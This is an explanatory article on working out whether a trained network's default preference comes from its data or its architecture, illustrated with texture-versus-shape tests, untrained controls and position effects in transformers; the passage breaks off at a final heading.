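# How to tell whether a trained model's default preference comes from its data or its architecture

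## What a default preference is and where it can come from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the text of a prompt, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum.

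The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, which units connect to which, and what operations they perform. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a small filter slides across the whole picture, so the same few weights process every patch. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an operation called attention lets each position in the input use information from the others.

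Training sets the weights. It starts from some initial weights, either random or left over from earlier training, and a formula, the objective or loss, scores how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. The basic step, as Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, present it, is

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the training examples, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The rule for taking such steps is the optimiser. Language models go through training at least twice. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, and post-training then shapes the result into an assistant. Fine-tuning is the general word for training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

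A trained network often has a default preference, or prior, which is something it favours when the input does not settle the answer. An image classifier may rely on texture when an object's texture and shape match different classes. A language model may give more weight to the start of a long prompt than to its middle.

Inductive bias is a related term with a different meaning. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, used "bias" for any basis on which a learner picks one general rule over another, "other than strict consistency with the instances". For a neural network, inductive bias is everything other than the training data that influences which solution the network finds. Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give the example of a learner that has to work out which blocks are stable on a table from two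 cases, a small blue cube that is stable and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these cases. A learner biased towards colour will predict that a small blue sphere is stable, while one biased towards shape will predict that it isn't.

The learner's response to the blue sphere reveals a default preference. In this story, the preference comes from inductive bias, because the two training cases support both rules equally. If the learner had first received a hundred blocks of mixed colours in which only shape mattered, it could show the same preference for shape, but the preference would then come from data.

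### The possible sources

Training data can carry a preference that nobody intended. For example, dense retrievers, which turn a query and a document into lists of numbers and rank documents by how well the lists match, tend to do worse when the relevant passage comes late in a document. Yu, Han and Park (2026) point out in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* that news articles put the key information first, and that the relevant passages in MS MARCO, a dataset often used to train retrievers, also cluster near the beginning.

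Augmentation means making random changes to the training examples, such as cropping, blurring or rotating them. Arbel and colleagues count it as a kind of inductive bias, because whoever chooses the distortions has to know which ones leave the right answer unchanged. But it also changes the data the network receives, so an experimenter looking for the source of a preference has to track it separately.

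The objective determines what training rewards. The contrastive objective commonly used to train retrievers rewards any feature that separates the right document from the wrong ones. If the right passage is usually near the top, position is such a feature, and the objective rewards it in the same way as content.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast. The optimiser is easier to overlook because many people think it affects only speed. They trained small networks, each with one of three optimisers, on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and their internal representations took up fewer dimensions than those of networks trained with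 the other two optimisers from the same initial weights. Such differences may not show up in accuracy. In *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, the optimiser determined which of several near-optimal functions training produced, even when test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

The architecture includes the format in which input reaches the network. In language models, a program called the tokeniser sets this format by splitting text into subwords from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the vocabulary, "hello" may arrive as one piece or as "he" and "llo".

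The last source of a default preference is the model's initial weights. How much random initial weights matter depends on the setting, and weights left over from earlier training can matter a great deal. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that initial weights tuned across many related tasks can shrink the performance differences between architectures, and sometimes remove them.

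People often use "architecture" loosely to mean everything on this list except the training data, which causes confusion. For example, Arbel and colleagues attribute the texture preference of convolutional networks to their design, but the remedy they describe is to change the training images. If new images remove the preference while the design stays the same, the design alone cannot have caused it.

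### Why the finished model does not reveal the source

A toy case shows the difficulty. Suppose a learner is estimating how often an attempt succeeds. A standard way to represent its belief is a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b act like counts of successes and failures. The learner's best estimate is the mean, a/(a + b). After s more successes and f more failures, the belief becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

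Suppose a preset learner starts with Beta(8, 2) and receives no relevant data. A taught learner starts with Beta(1, 1), which favours no rate over any other, and then receives eight trials with seven successes and one failure. Its distribution becomes Beta(1 + 7, 1 + 1), which is Beta(8, 2). Both learners now estimate the rate as 8/10 = 0.8. Because their distributions are identical, they also give the same result for any other question about the rate, including how certain the estimate is.

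More training does not distinguish the two learners either. If both finished learners train on the mirror image of the eight trials, with one success and seven failures, both move to Beta(9, 9), and their answer becomes 0.5. Retraining from the start on mirrored data does distinguish them. The taught learner, retrained from Beta(1, 1) on the mirrored trials alone, ends at Beta(2, 8), with the answer 0.2. The preset learner had no relevant data to mirror, so the same treatment leaves its answer at 0.8.

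| | Preset learner | Taught learner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Relevant data | none | 7 successes, 1 failure |
| Final answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer after further training on mirrored trials | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer after a fresh start with its own data mirrored | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Likewise, two networks with the same architecture and weights give the same output for every input, whatever their histories. In practice, networks almost never end up with identical weights, so some trace of a network's history may survive inside it, but the preference alone doesn't show where it came from. To find the source, someone has to change a suspected cause and train again, or find a natural comparison that serves the same purpose.

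### Two counterfactual questions

Asking whether a default preference comes from the data or the architecture means asking whether it would persist if the same architecture were trained on different data, and whether it would persist if a different architecture were trained on the same data.

Each question compares a model that exists with one that does not. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, write this out for one small piece of design, the presence of a subword v in the tokeniser's vocabulary. Let Y₁(v) be the average log-probability that a model gives to the characters of v when the vocabulary contains v, and Y₀(v) the same quantity for a model whose vocabulary lacks it. The causal effect is

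ψ(v) = Y₁(v) − Y₀(v)

and for any one model only one of the two terms is observable. Training a second model for every subword would cost far too much. Lesci and colleagues instead used the fact that common tokenisers rank candidate subwords and keep the first so many thousand. Subwords just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so the ones that missed it can stand in for the missing term. In models with fewer than 100 million weights, inclusion raised the probability of the characters by up to 17 times. At 850 million weights the factor was about 2.7. They also prove that the effect would be zero in a model that matched the true distribution of text exactly, so what they measured is a preference that depends on the model being imperfect.

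The influence of data is usually easier to test. Yu and colleagues took eight pretrained language models, some of them encoders, in which each word can draw on the whole text, and others decoders, in which each word draws only on what comes before it. They fine-tuned every model as a retriever on four datasets of about 41,000 examples each. The relevant passage was always at the beginning of the document in one dataset, always in the middle in another, always at the end in a third, and spread evenly in the fourth. In all eight models, the preferred position followed the fine-tuning data. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, scored 0.672 on early answers and 0.407 on late ones after training on beginnings, compared with 0.415 and 0.702 after training on ends.

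That is strong evidence that the direction of the preference can come from data whatever the architecture. It is weaker evidence about the architecture's own effect. Before fine-tuning, the encoders leaned mildly towards the start of a document and the decoders towards the end, and some of these tendencies survived. Because the models differed in both architecture and pretraining, the experiment cannot show which of the two the remaining tendencies came from.

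Putting the two questions together gives four possible outcomes:

- The preference changes with the data and persists across designs. It is data-inherited.
- The preference persists across datasets and changes with the design. It is architecture-imposed.
- The preference persists under both changes. Either something that stayed fixed produces it, such as the objective or a regularity common to all the datasets, or data and design would each be enough alone.
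- The preference changes under both. Data and design both contribute, and they may interact.

Data and architecture interact when the effect of the data depends on the architecture. Suppose design A goes by texture in 80% of undecided cases when trained on ordinary photographs and 50% when trained on altered ones, while design B does so in 50% of cases with either kind. Changing either the data or the design then removes the whole 30-point preference. If we credit each factor with the points removed by changing it, the total is 60, twice the actual preference, so the preference can't be divided into separate shares. If altering the data lowered the rate by the same number of points in both designs, there would be no interaction and separate shares would make sense. Gordon and Desjardins noted in 1995 that biases may reinforce each other or conflict, and that few researchers had studied this.

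A new architecture needs new initial weights and often different optimiser settings, so carelessly swapping architectures changes several possible sources of the preference at once.

### The answer depends on the stage of training

Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced. Whatever the network learned from the pretraining text is then inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, because it doesn't come from the fine-tuning data. A preference that is data-inherited over all of training can therefore be built in relative to fine-tuning.

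In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words of text. They also used the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model on sentence-classification tasks that either of two rules could solve equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the".

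Most of the models could represent both features, yet those with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly adopted the superficial rule. Only the 30-billion-word model preferred the grammatical rule with any consistency, and even it often chose the superficial one. The 1-billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the superficial one, while the models with 10 and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. Models trained on different amounts of text could also differ in size, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the amount of text.

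A later training stage does not always erase preferences from an earlier one. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score answers and so steer post-training. They built one from Meta's Llama and one from Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based one did, and ranked words about love and friendship lower. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. In runs on another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases. Across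 32 biases, models with the same pretrained model had more similar patterns than models with the same instruction data.

Both results show the training stage at which the preference arises, but not whether it comes from the data or the architecture, because Llama and Gemma differ in both their pretraining text and their design.

Pretraining also does not always influence the fine-tuned solution. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a very simple kind of network mathematically. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, and training selects the one with the smallest total penalty, summed over the input features. The penalty for using a feature is lower if pretraining relied on that feature, by an amount that depends on the size of the weights from which pretraining started. When those initial weights were very large,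 the pretrained values drop out of the formula and pretraining has no effect on the fine-tuned solution. What pretraining learned therefore acts as a built-in bias only under certain conditions, which depend partly on the initial weights.

### The order of the procedures

It makes sense to run the easier tests first, since they can show that a harder one is unnecessary or would test for the wrong cause. The untrained control in the table below can also be used to test for simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to represent or learn simple functions over complex ones.

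| Procedure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the preference, by setting two cues against each other or removing one | Whether a preference exists and how strong it is | Where it comes from |
| Untrained control: give the same test to the same network with random weights | Whether the preference is there before any learning | Whether training would create or remove it |
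| Compute what the data alone would teach | Whether the data contain a regularity that could produce the preference | Whether the network learned it from that regularity |
| Altered-data retraining: change one regularity and train the same design again | Whether the preference follows the data in that design | What another design would do |
| Equal-evidence training set: train on data that support two rules equally | Which rule the learner's own bias selects | Which part of the learner is responsible |
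| Vary data, architecture and initial weights together | Separate effects and interactions | The effect of anything held fixed |

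## Measuring the preference before asking where it came from

A search for the source of a preference can go wrong if the test produced part of that preference. This may have happened with image classifiers. Researchers have spent years asking why these networks classify images by texture rather than shape, and most have measured the preference with the same 1,280 pictures, which several groups now think are faulty.

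### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made the pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried removing texture by showing networks silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but this was hard to interpret because networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on anything that looks very unlike a photograph. So the researchers made pictures that look roughly photographic but fit two answers at once.

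The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side, all from 16 everyday categories. A style transfer algorithm then repainted an object from one category with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly.

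People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The networks, which had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, classified the same pictures. The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Any other answer drops out of the calculation.

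People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four models are convolutional networks, and ResNet-50 became the usual test case in later work.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the test result depends heavily on the training data, though it is less clear what the test measures.

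### Faults in the pictures and in the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the test:

- Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with texture. When a network answers "chair" to a boat painted in chair texture, it may be responding to parts of chairs.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from the whole picture, so it receives more evidence for the texture class even if it has no leaning of its own.
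- The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

The faults in the pictures push networks towards texture and the icons push people towards shape, so all three would widen the gap between networks and people.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people could recognise the shapes and textures in cue-conflict pictures. Agreement among 88 participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. If people can't agree on what a texture is, it's hard to interpret a network's success or failure at recognising it.

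The shape-bias formula can also mislead. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a standard ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of pictures and the texture answer for 48.4%, a shape bias of 19.5%. Applying an edge filter to half the training pictures raised the shape bias to 24.8%, but shape answers rose only to 12.8%, while texture answers fell to 38.9%. The fall in texture answers alone would have raised the shape bias to 23.1%, so most of the gain came from a loss of texture recognition.

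The measured preference also depends on which answers are permitted. Kim and colleagues averaged results over many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When they considered all the labels, the networks got 4% of shapes and 21% of textures right, so shape made up 16% of the correct answers. When they restricted the answers to a preselected set, as the original test does, the same networks got 20% of shapes and 30% of textures right on the same pictures, and shape's share rose to 40%.

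A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses shape better. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both animals, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a network can't raise this score by getting worse at recognising texture. Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias a lot but barely raised the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training, which uses pictures with small alterations designed to cause errors. The jump from 22% to 81% is therefore good evidence that the networks stopped following texture, but much weaker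 evidence that they started using the overall arrangement of parts.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with cleaner pictures, each carrying either a shape or a texture. They score each picture as 1 divided by the rank the model gives the correct label, so first place scores 1, second 1/2 and hundredth 1/100, whereas the old test counted only correct answers. They then average the scores separately for shape pictures and texture pictures. Texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. A ResNet-50 that scores 0.77 for texture on the old pictures scores 0.49 on the new ones, which amounts to no preference.

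I would not read this as proof that the preference never existed, because the new test doesn't make the cues compete. It compares how well the network recognises each cue alone, using classes chosen for their distinctive shapes or textures, so part of the drop may come from measuring something else.

Still, the choice of test can change which factors appear to cause the preference. Adversarial training significantly increases shape preference as measured on the old pictures, but has no significant effect on the new ones.

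### Removing a cue

Burgert and colleagues proposed a suppression test, which measures how much accuracy falls when one cue is removed. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written labels instead of icons.

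The table gives the accuracy on altered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on intact ones.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT, a transformer for images | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
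| CLIP ViT, trained on pictures with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced but only 28% when local shape is disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks like this one rely mainly on local shape, but that the architecture doesn't determine this reliance, because the same architecture keeps 62% of its accuracy under local shape disruption when trained with a modern recipe. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, keeps only 24% despite an elaborate training recipe, so they leave open the possibility that architecture contributes.

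The 80% and 28% are hard to compare directly because the test removes much more of the shape than of the texture. By the group's measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture (0.52 on a scale where the intact picture scores 1), whereas the 6×6 shuffle leaves only 0.18 of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape might lower the 80% considerably, but it would also blur the edges.

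Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. Burgert and colleagues checked for this by drawing the grid lines over unshuffled pictures. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, and shuffling cut it to 7%, so the false edges account for a substantial part of the loss but not all. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling, which is better evidence that displacing the pieces itself does damage.

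A similar worry applies to the rise from 28% to 62%. The modern recipe trains for 600 passes through the data instead of 100, and its augmentation includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. This trains the network to recognise objects from fragments with hard borders. Tolerance of the borders alone can't explain much, since the lines of the 8×8 grid cut the modern ResNet-50 to 55%, almost the same as the standard one. But shuffling cut the modern network only to 34%, compared with 7% for the standard one. Training on displaced fragments could explain that difference without any broader change in how the network recognises objects.

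The scoring rule makes a smaller difference. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Counting the top answer whatever its probability raises the standard network's figure from 28% to 36% but does not change the overall pattern.

They then trained ResNet-50 from random weights on other kinds of image. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than those trained on ordinary photographs, and networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Because the architecture was the same throughout, these differences suggest that the preference comes from the data and the task, even if the exact percentages are open to question.

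### Preference, reliance and representation

Even with perfect pictures, the conflict test and the suppression test could give different results, because they measure different things. A toy network shows why. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. Let t be the class that the texture points to and s the class that the shape points to. The network computes

z = 2t + s

and answers with the sign of z. In ordinary pictures t and s agree, and the network is always right.

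If the cues conflict, with t = +1 and s = −1, then z = 1 and the answer follows texture. The same happens for every conflict picture, so the texture preference is 100%. If we remove the texture by setting t = 0, then z = s and the network is still always right, so by the suppression test it doesn't rely on texture at all. It doesn't rely on shape either, because setting s = 0 gives z = 2t, which is also always right. When two cues carry the same information, a network may strongly prefer one and still be accurate when either is removed.

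A ResNet-50 can follow texture in 78% of the decided conflicts and still keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced, because the conflict test measures which cue the network follows when the two disagree, while the suppression test measures how much its accuracy depends on a cue.

If the toy network had an extra internal unit that recorded colour but had no effect on the output, anyone who inspected that unit could read off the colour perfectly. What the network represents is a third quantity, which researchers usually measure by decoding. They train a simple classifier to predict a property from the network's internal activity.

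Hermann and colleagues did this for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They could extract more information about shape from the later layers than the networks' answers reflected, and some of that information was lost before the output. The group's other experiments confirm that such networks can learn to classify by shape. Warstadt and colleagues found a similar gap for grammatical features in their language models.

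Decoding has its own limits. *Shape or Texture* (2021) argues that decoding one label per picture doesn't show how well the network encodes which pixels belong to the object. A successful decoder also shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it.

### A test with minimal pictures

Kayyam (2026) continued the dispute at the ICML machine learning conference with *CNNs Don't See Shape*, which defends the claim that CNNs prefer texture. Kayyam criticises the first of the earlier tests for putting texture in the background and the second for leaving traces of the cue it is supposed to remove. Kayyam's own images are 28×28 pixels and contain either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at varying positions and sizes. Either shape or texture alone is enough to tell the classes apart.

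Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch on 5,000 such pictures, ten times each: an ordinary convolutional network, a convolutional network with sparse activity (few units active at once), a small transformer, and a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. All four solved the task when the cues agreed. When Kayyam swapped the fillings, the networks' answers followed texture, so their accuracy by shape collapsed. They also did better on pictures with only texture than on pictures with only shape, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed.

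The abstract published under the title *Position* attributes apparent shape preferences to reliance on local fragments rather than on the relations between parts that make up an object's overall form. This is closer than it sounds to the findings of Burgert and colleagues, whose standard ResNet-50 also did fairly well when large pieces of a picture were rearranged, and badly when the pieces were small. Both accounts describe a network that needs fragments of moderate size but doesn't much need their arrangement. Some of the disagreement is about what to call the fragments, since Geirhos and colleagues counted a field of repeated bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

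The disagreement about the source is more serious. Kayyam holds that the texture preference comes from the architecture, and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. Kayyam argues that convolutional filters respond to small neighbourhoods, and that pooling, which merges the outputs from nearby positions, discards the exact spatial relations that define an object's form. As experimental evidence, Kayyam cites the sparse network, which followed shape more often than the ordinary one with the same data and objective.

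That is evidence that a structural change can shift the preference, but it doesn't show that convolution causes it. The gain did not carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets of digits and clothing. Doshi and colleagues found something similar in larger networks, where keeping only the most active units raised shape bias but didn't change the anagram score.

The multilayer perceptron is a bigger problem for the claim. It has no convolution or pooling, yet texture-only pictures still gave better results than shape-only ones. Kayyam says that any texture reliance in this network must come from the data. Something common to all four designs could explain the result just as well. Stripes and dots may be easier for any network to learn than the outline of a small square. The texture-only pictures also had texture over the whole image, which gives texture the same advantage that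 Kayyam criticises in the original conflict test.

The rise from 22% to 81% followed training on stylised pictures, but Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour without changing the underlying mechanism, and that networks return to texture when the images change. The anagram results give this reply some support. However, they also include two image transformers of the same type and size (ViT-B/16) with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). The one trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6% on the anagrams, and the one trained to match pictures with text scored 77.8%. In transformers, at least, training greatly affects how much the model uses overall arrangement. This doesn't refute Kayyam's claim, which concerns purely feed-forward convolutional networks.

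### Probing a model by fine-tuning it

The tests so far examine a finished network, but sometimes it is more useful to know what a pretrained model will tend to learn next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measure this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a model many times, each time on a small artificial dataset that leaves most answers open, and study how the model answers the rest.

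One of their examples is a walker on a line with five positions. The input is a list of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the position where the walker ends up. For each small dataset, they assign every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few sequences with those labels. A model with a bias towards positions should then give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. Vafa and colleagues compute two scores:

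R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores are necessary. A model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R of 1, but its D is 0.

Running the probe on both pretrained models and copies that started from random weights helps find the source of a preference. For an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, R was 0.46 from random weights and 0.78 after pretraining on walks, while D rose from 0.72 to 0.92. For a transformer, R rose from 0.27 to 0.48 and D fell from 0.74 to 0.68. The gap between the two designs at random weights can't come from pretraining data, because those copies had no pretraining. The change within each design comes from pretraining. The random-weight copies did train on the small datasets, so their results still reflect some learning.

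The same method gave a more surprising result for the board game Othello. Pretraining on game records left the transformer's R at about 0.70 and lowered its D from 0.84 to 0.62. This is partly because the pretrained models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. Pretraining had rewarded the models for predicting legal moves, which doesn't require distinguishing between such boards.

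Accurate predictions are therefore a poor guide to this kind of bias. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Decoding might not have revealed this, because several descriptions of the same system may be decodable from a model, and only some of them affect what it learns next.

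### Matching the measure to the question

Each measure suits a different question about origin.

| Question about the source | Measure | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Why does one cue win when two disagree? | Cue conflict, repeated after a change of data or design | Whether people recognise both cues, and how often each cue gives the answer |
| Why does the model fail without a certain cue? | Suppression, repeated in the same way | How much of each cue the alteration removes, and whether training included similar alterations |
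| Does the design prevent the model from carrying the information? | Decoding | The same decoder on the network with random weights |
| What does earlier training contribute to later learning? | Inductive bias probe | The same probe from random weights |

Decoding is more useful for ruling out an architectural explanation than for supporting one. A decoder can recover shape from the later layers of convolutional networks, so their design doesn't stop shape information from reaching those layers. If the decoder had failed, the cause could have been either the design or the training.

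The other measures can mislead when the change under study also affects the test. Training on stylised pictures makes a network familiar with the look of the conflict images, and CutMix does something similar for shuffled images. Using two tests that work differently gives some protection. If retraining changes the conflict score but not the anagram score, as stylised training did, the experimenter has found a cause of the weaker texture preference but still has to explain why the network makes so little use of overall shape.

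## Testing the network before it has been trained

When a test reveals a preference, the easiest first step in finding its source is to run the same test on the same network with random weights. This is called an untrained control. If the preference shows up there too, learning wasn't needed to produce it. Researchers have used untrained controls to find out whether random networks favour simple functions or particular edge orientations, and whether transformers favour some positions in a prompt.

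Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, trained a decoder to identify which of six research sites a brain scan came from, using models pretrained on large collections of medical scans and an untrained copy. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the decoder scored 0.956 with the untrained copy, compared with 0.948 with a model pretrained on brain scans and 0.926 with one pretrained on CT scans. Without the untrained copy as a control, the high scores could have been mistaken for evidence that pretraining had taught the models to recognise the site.

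The architecture wasn't the source either. Rahbar shrank each scan to 12×12×12 points and gave those 1,728 numbers directly to the decoder, without a network, and the decoder scored 0.95. Scans from different sites look different, and the networks preserve that difference. The untrained control alone would have left the architecture as a possible explanation, so when an untrained network gives the same result as a trained one, it is worth checking whether the test inputs already contain the answer.

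### Setting up the control

The untrained control should differ from the trained network only in its weights. Both need the same input format, preprocessing, test items and scoring, and the control's random weights should come from the same distribution as the trained network's starting weights. These details matter because an untrained classifier can assign every input to the same class, depending on the preprocessing, the number of layers, the pooling and the activation function (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023, *Initial Guessing Bias*).

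The same finding shows why one random copy isn't enough. Before training, a classifier's output units are interchangeable, so the class it favours depends on the random draw of starting weights. One copy might call everything a cat and another might call everything a lorry. Over many copies, each of ten classes would be the favourite about a tenth of the time. The architecture makes the classifier favour some class, but not cats in particular, and an experimenter with a single copy couldn't tell the difference.

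The number of copies needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Rahbar built three untrained copies of each of three architectures. The three vision transformers scored 0.932, 0.942 and 0.875, averaging 0.916 with a standard error of about 0.02. Three copies are easily enough to rule out guessing here, but not enough to show that the vision transformer does worse than an architecture that averages 0.95.

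When a single trained network is compared with n random copies, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest even if training made no difference to the score. That chance is 1 in 4 with three copies and 1 in 20 with 19.

The choice of test data also adds noise. When Rahbar divided the people into training and test groups once, a pretrained model beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons on age, sex and diagnosis. When Rahbar averaged the results over 50 random divisions, a pretrained model led by that much in only one of the 30 comparisons, and the untrained model did in nine.

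### Shuffling the trained weights

Training changes both the sizes of the weights and their arrangement. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer tests the effect of size alone, because it keeps the same values but removes the learned arrangement. If random copies lack a preference and shuffled copies have it, the sizes of the trained weights are enough to produce it. If shuffled copies lack it too, the preference depends on how training arranged the weights.

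For example, *Complexity without chaos* (2012) reports that training stabilized the activity of recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Shuffling the trained weights among the existing connections removed this stability, even though it preserved the wiring and the distribution of weights. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) reports a similar result for image classifiers. After 500 or 2,000 training steps, the weights were a better starting point for further training than the original random ones, but shuffling them within layers removed the whole advantage.

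In the same experiments, shuffling only within each filter did slightly less damage, but it also changed the weights less, which may fully explain the difference. An experimenter who compares several shuffles should therefore report how much each one changed the weights.

### Why a transformer might favour both ends of a prompt

Language models often use information at the start and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". Researchers usually measure it by moving a relevant passage to different places in the prompt and recording how often the model answers correctly. Accuracy plotted against the passage's position can form a U-shaped curve.

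Two parts of the architecture could contribute. Causal masking lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, so a model can learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) without access to it. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so information can pass through a layer unchanged.

A prompt of four tokens and a network of two layers are enough to show the effect. With random weights, attention has no reason to favour one token over another, so each position takes a plain average of everything it can access. Leave out the residual connections for now. After the first layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 contains half of token 1 and half of token 2, and so on. In the second layer, position 4 averages these four mixtures. The shares of the tokens in the result are

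- token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52
- token 2: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.27
- token 3: (1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.15
- token 4: (1/4)/4 = 0.06

The last position matters most here because the model uses it to predict the next token. Token 1 has the largest share because it is part of all four mixtures, while token 4 is part of only one.

If each layer averages its input with its attention output, a quarter of the final result skips attention in both layers and comes entirely from token 4. Half goes through attention once, which gives each token an equal share, and the last quarter goes through twice, which gives the shares above. Token 4 therefore gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.39, and the four shares become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. These shares form a U-shape before any training.

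The U-shape is not guaranteed, however. It depends on the number of layers and on how much of each layer's input passes through unchanged.

| Layers | Part of each layer's input that skips attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | half | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | nine tenths | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

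### From four tokens to real models

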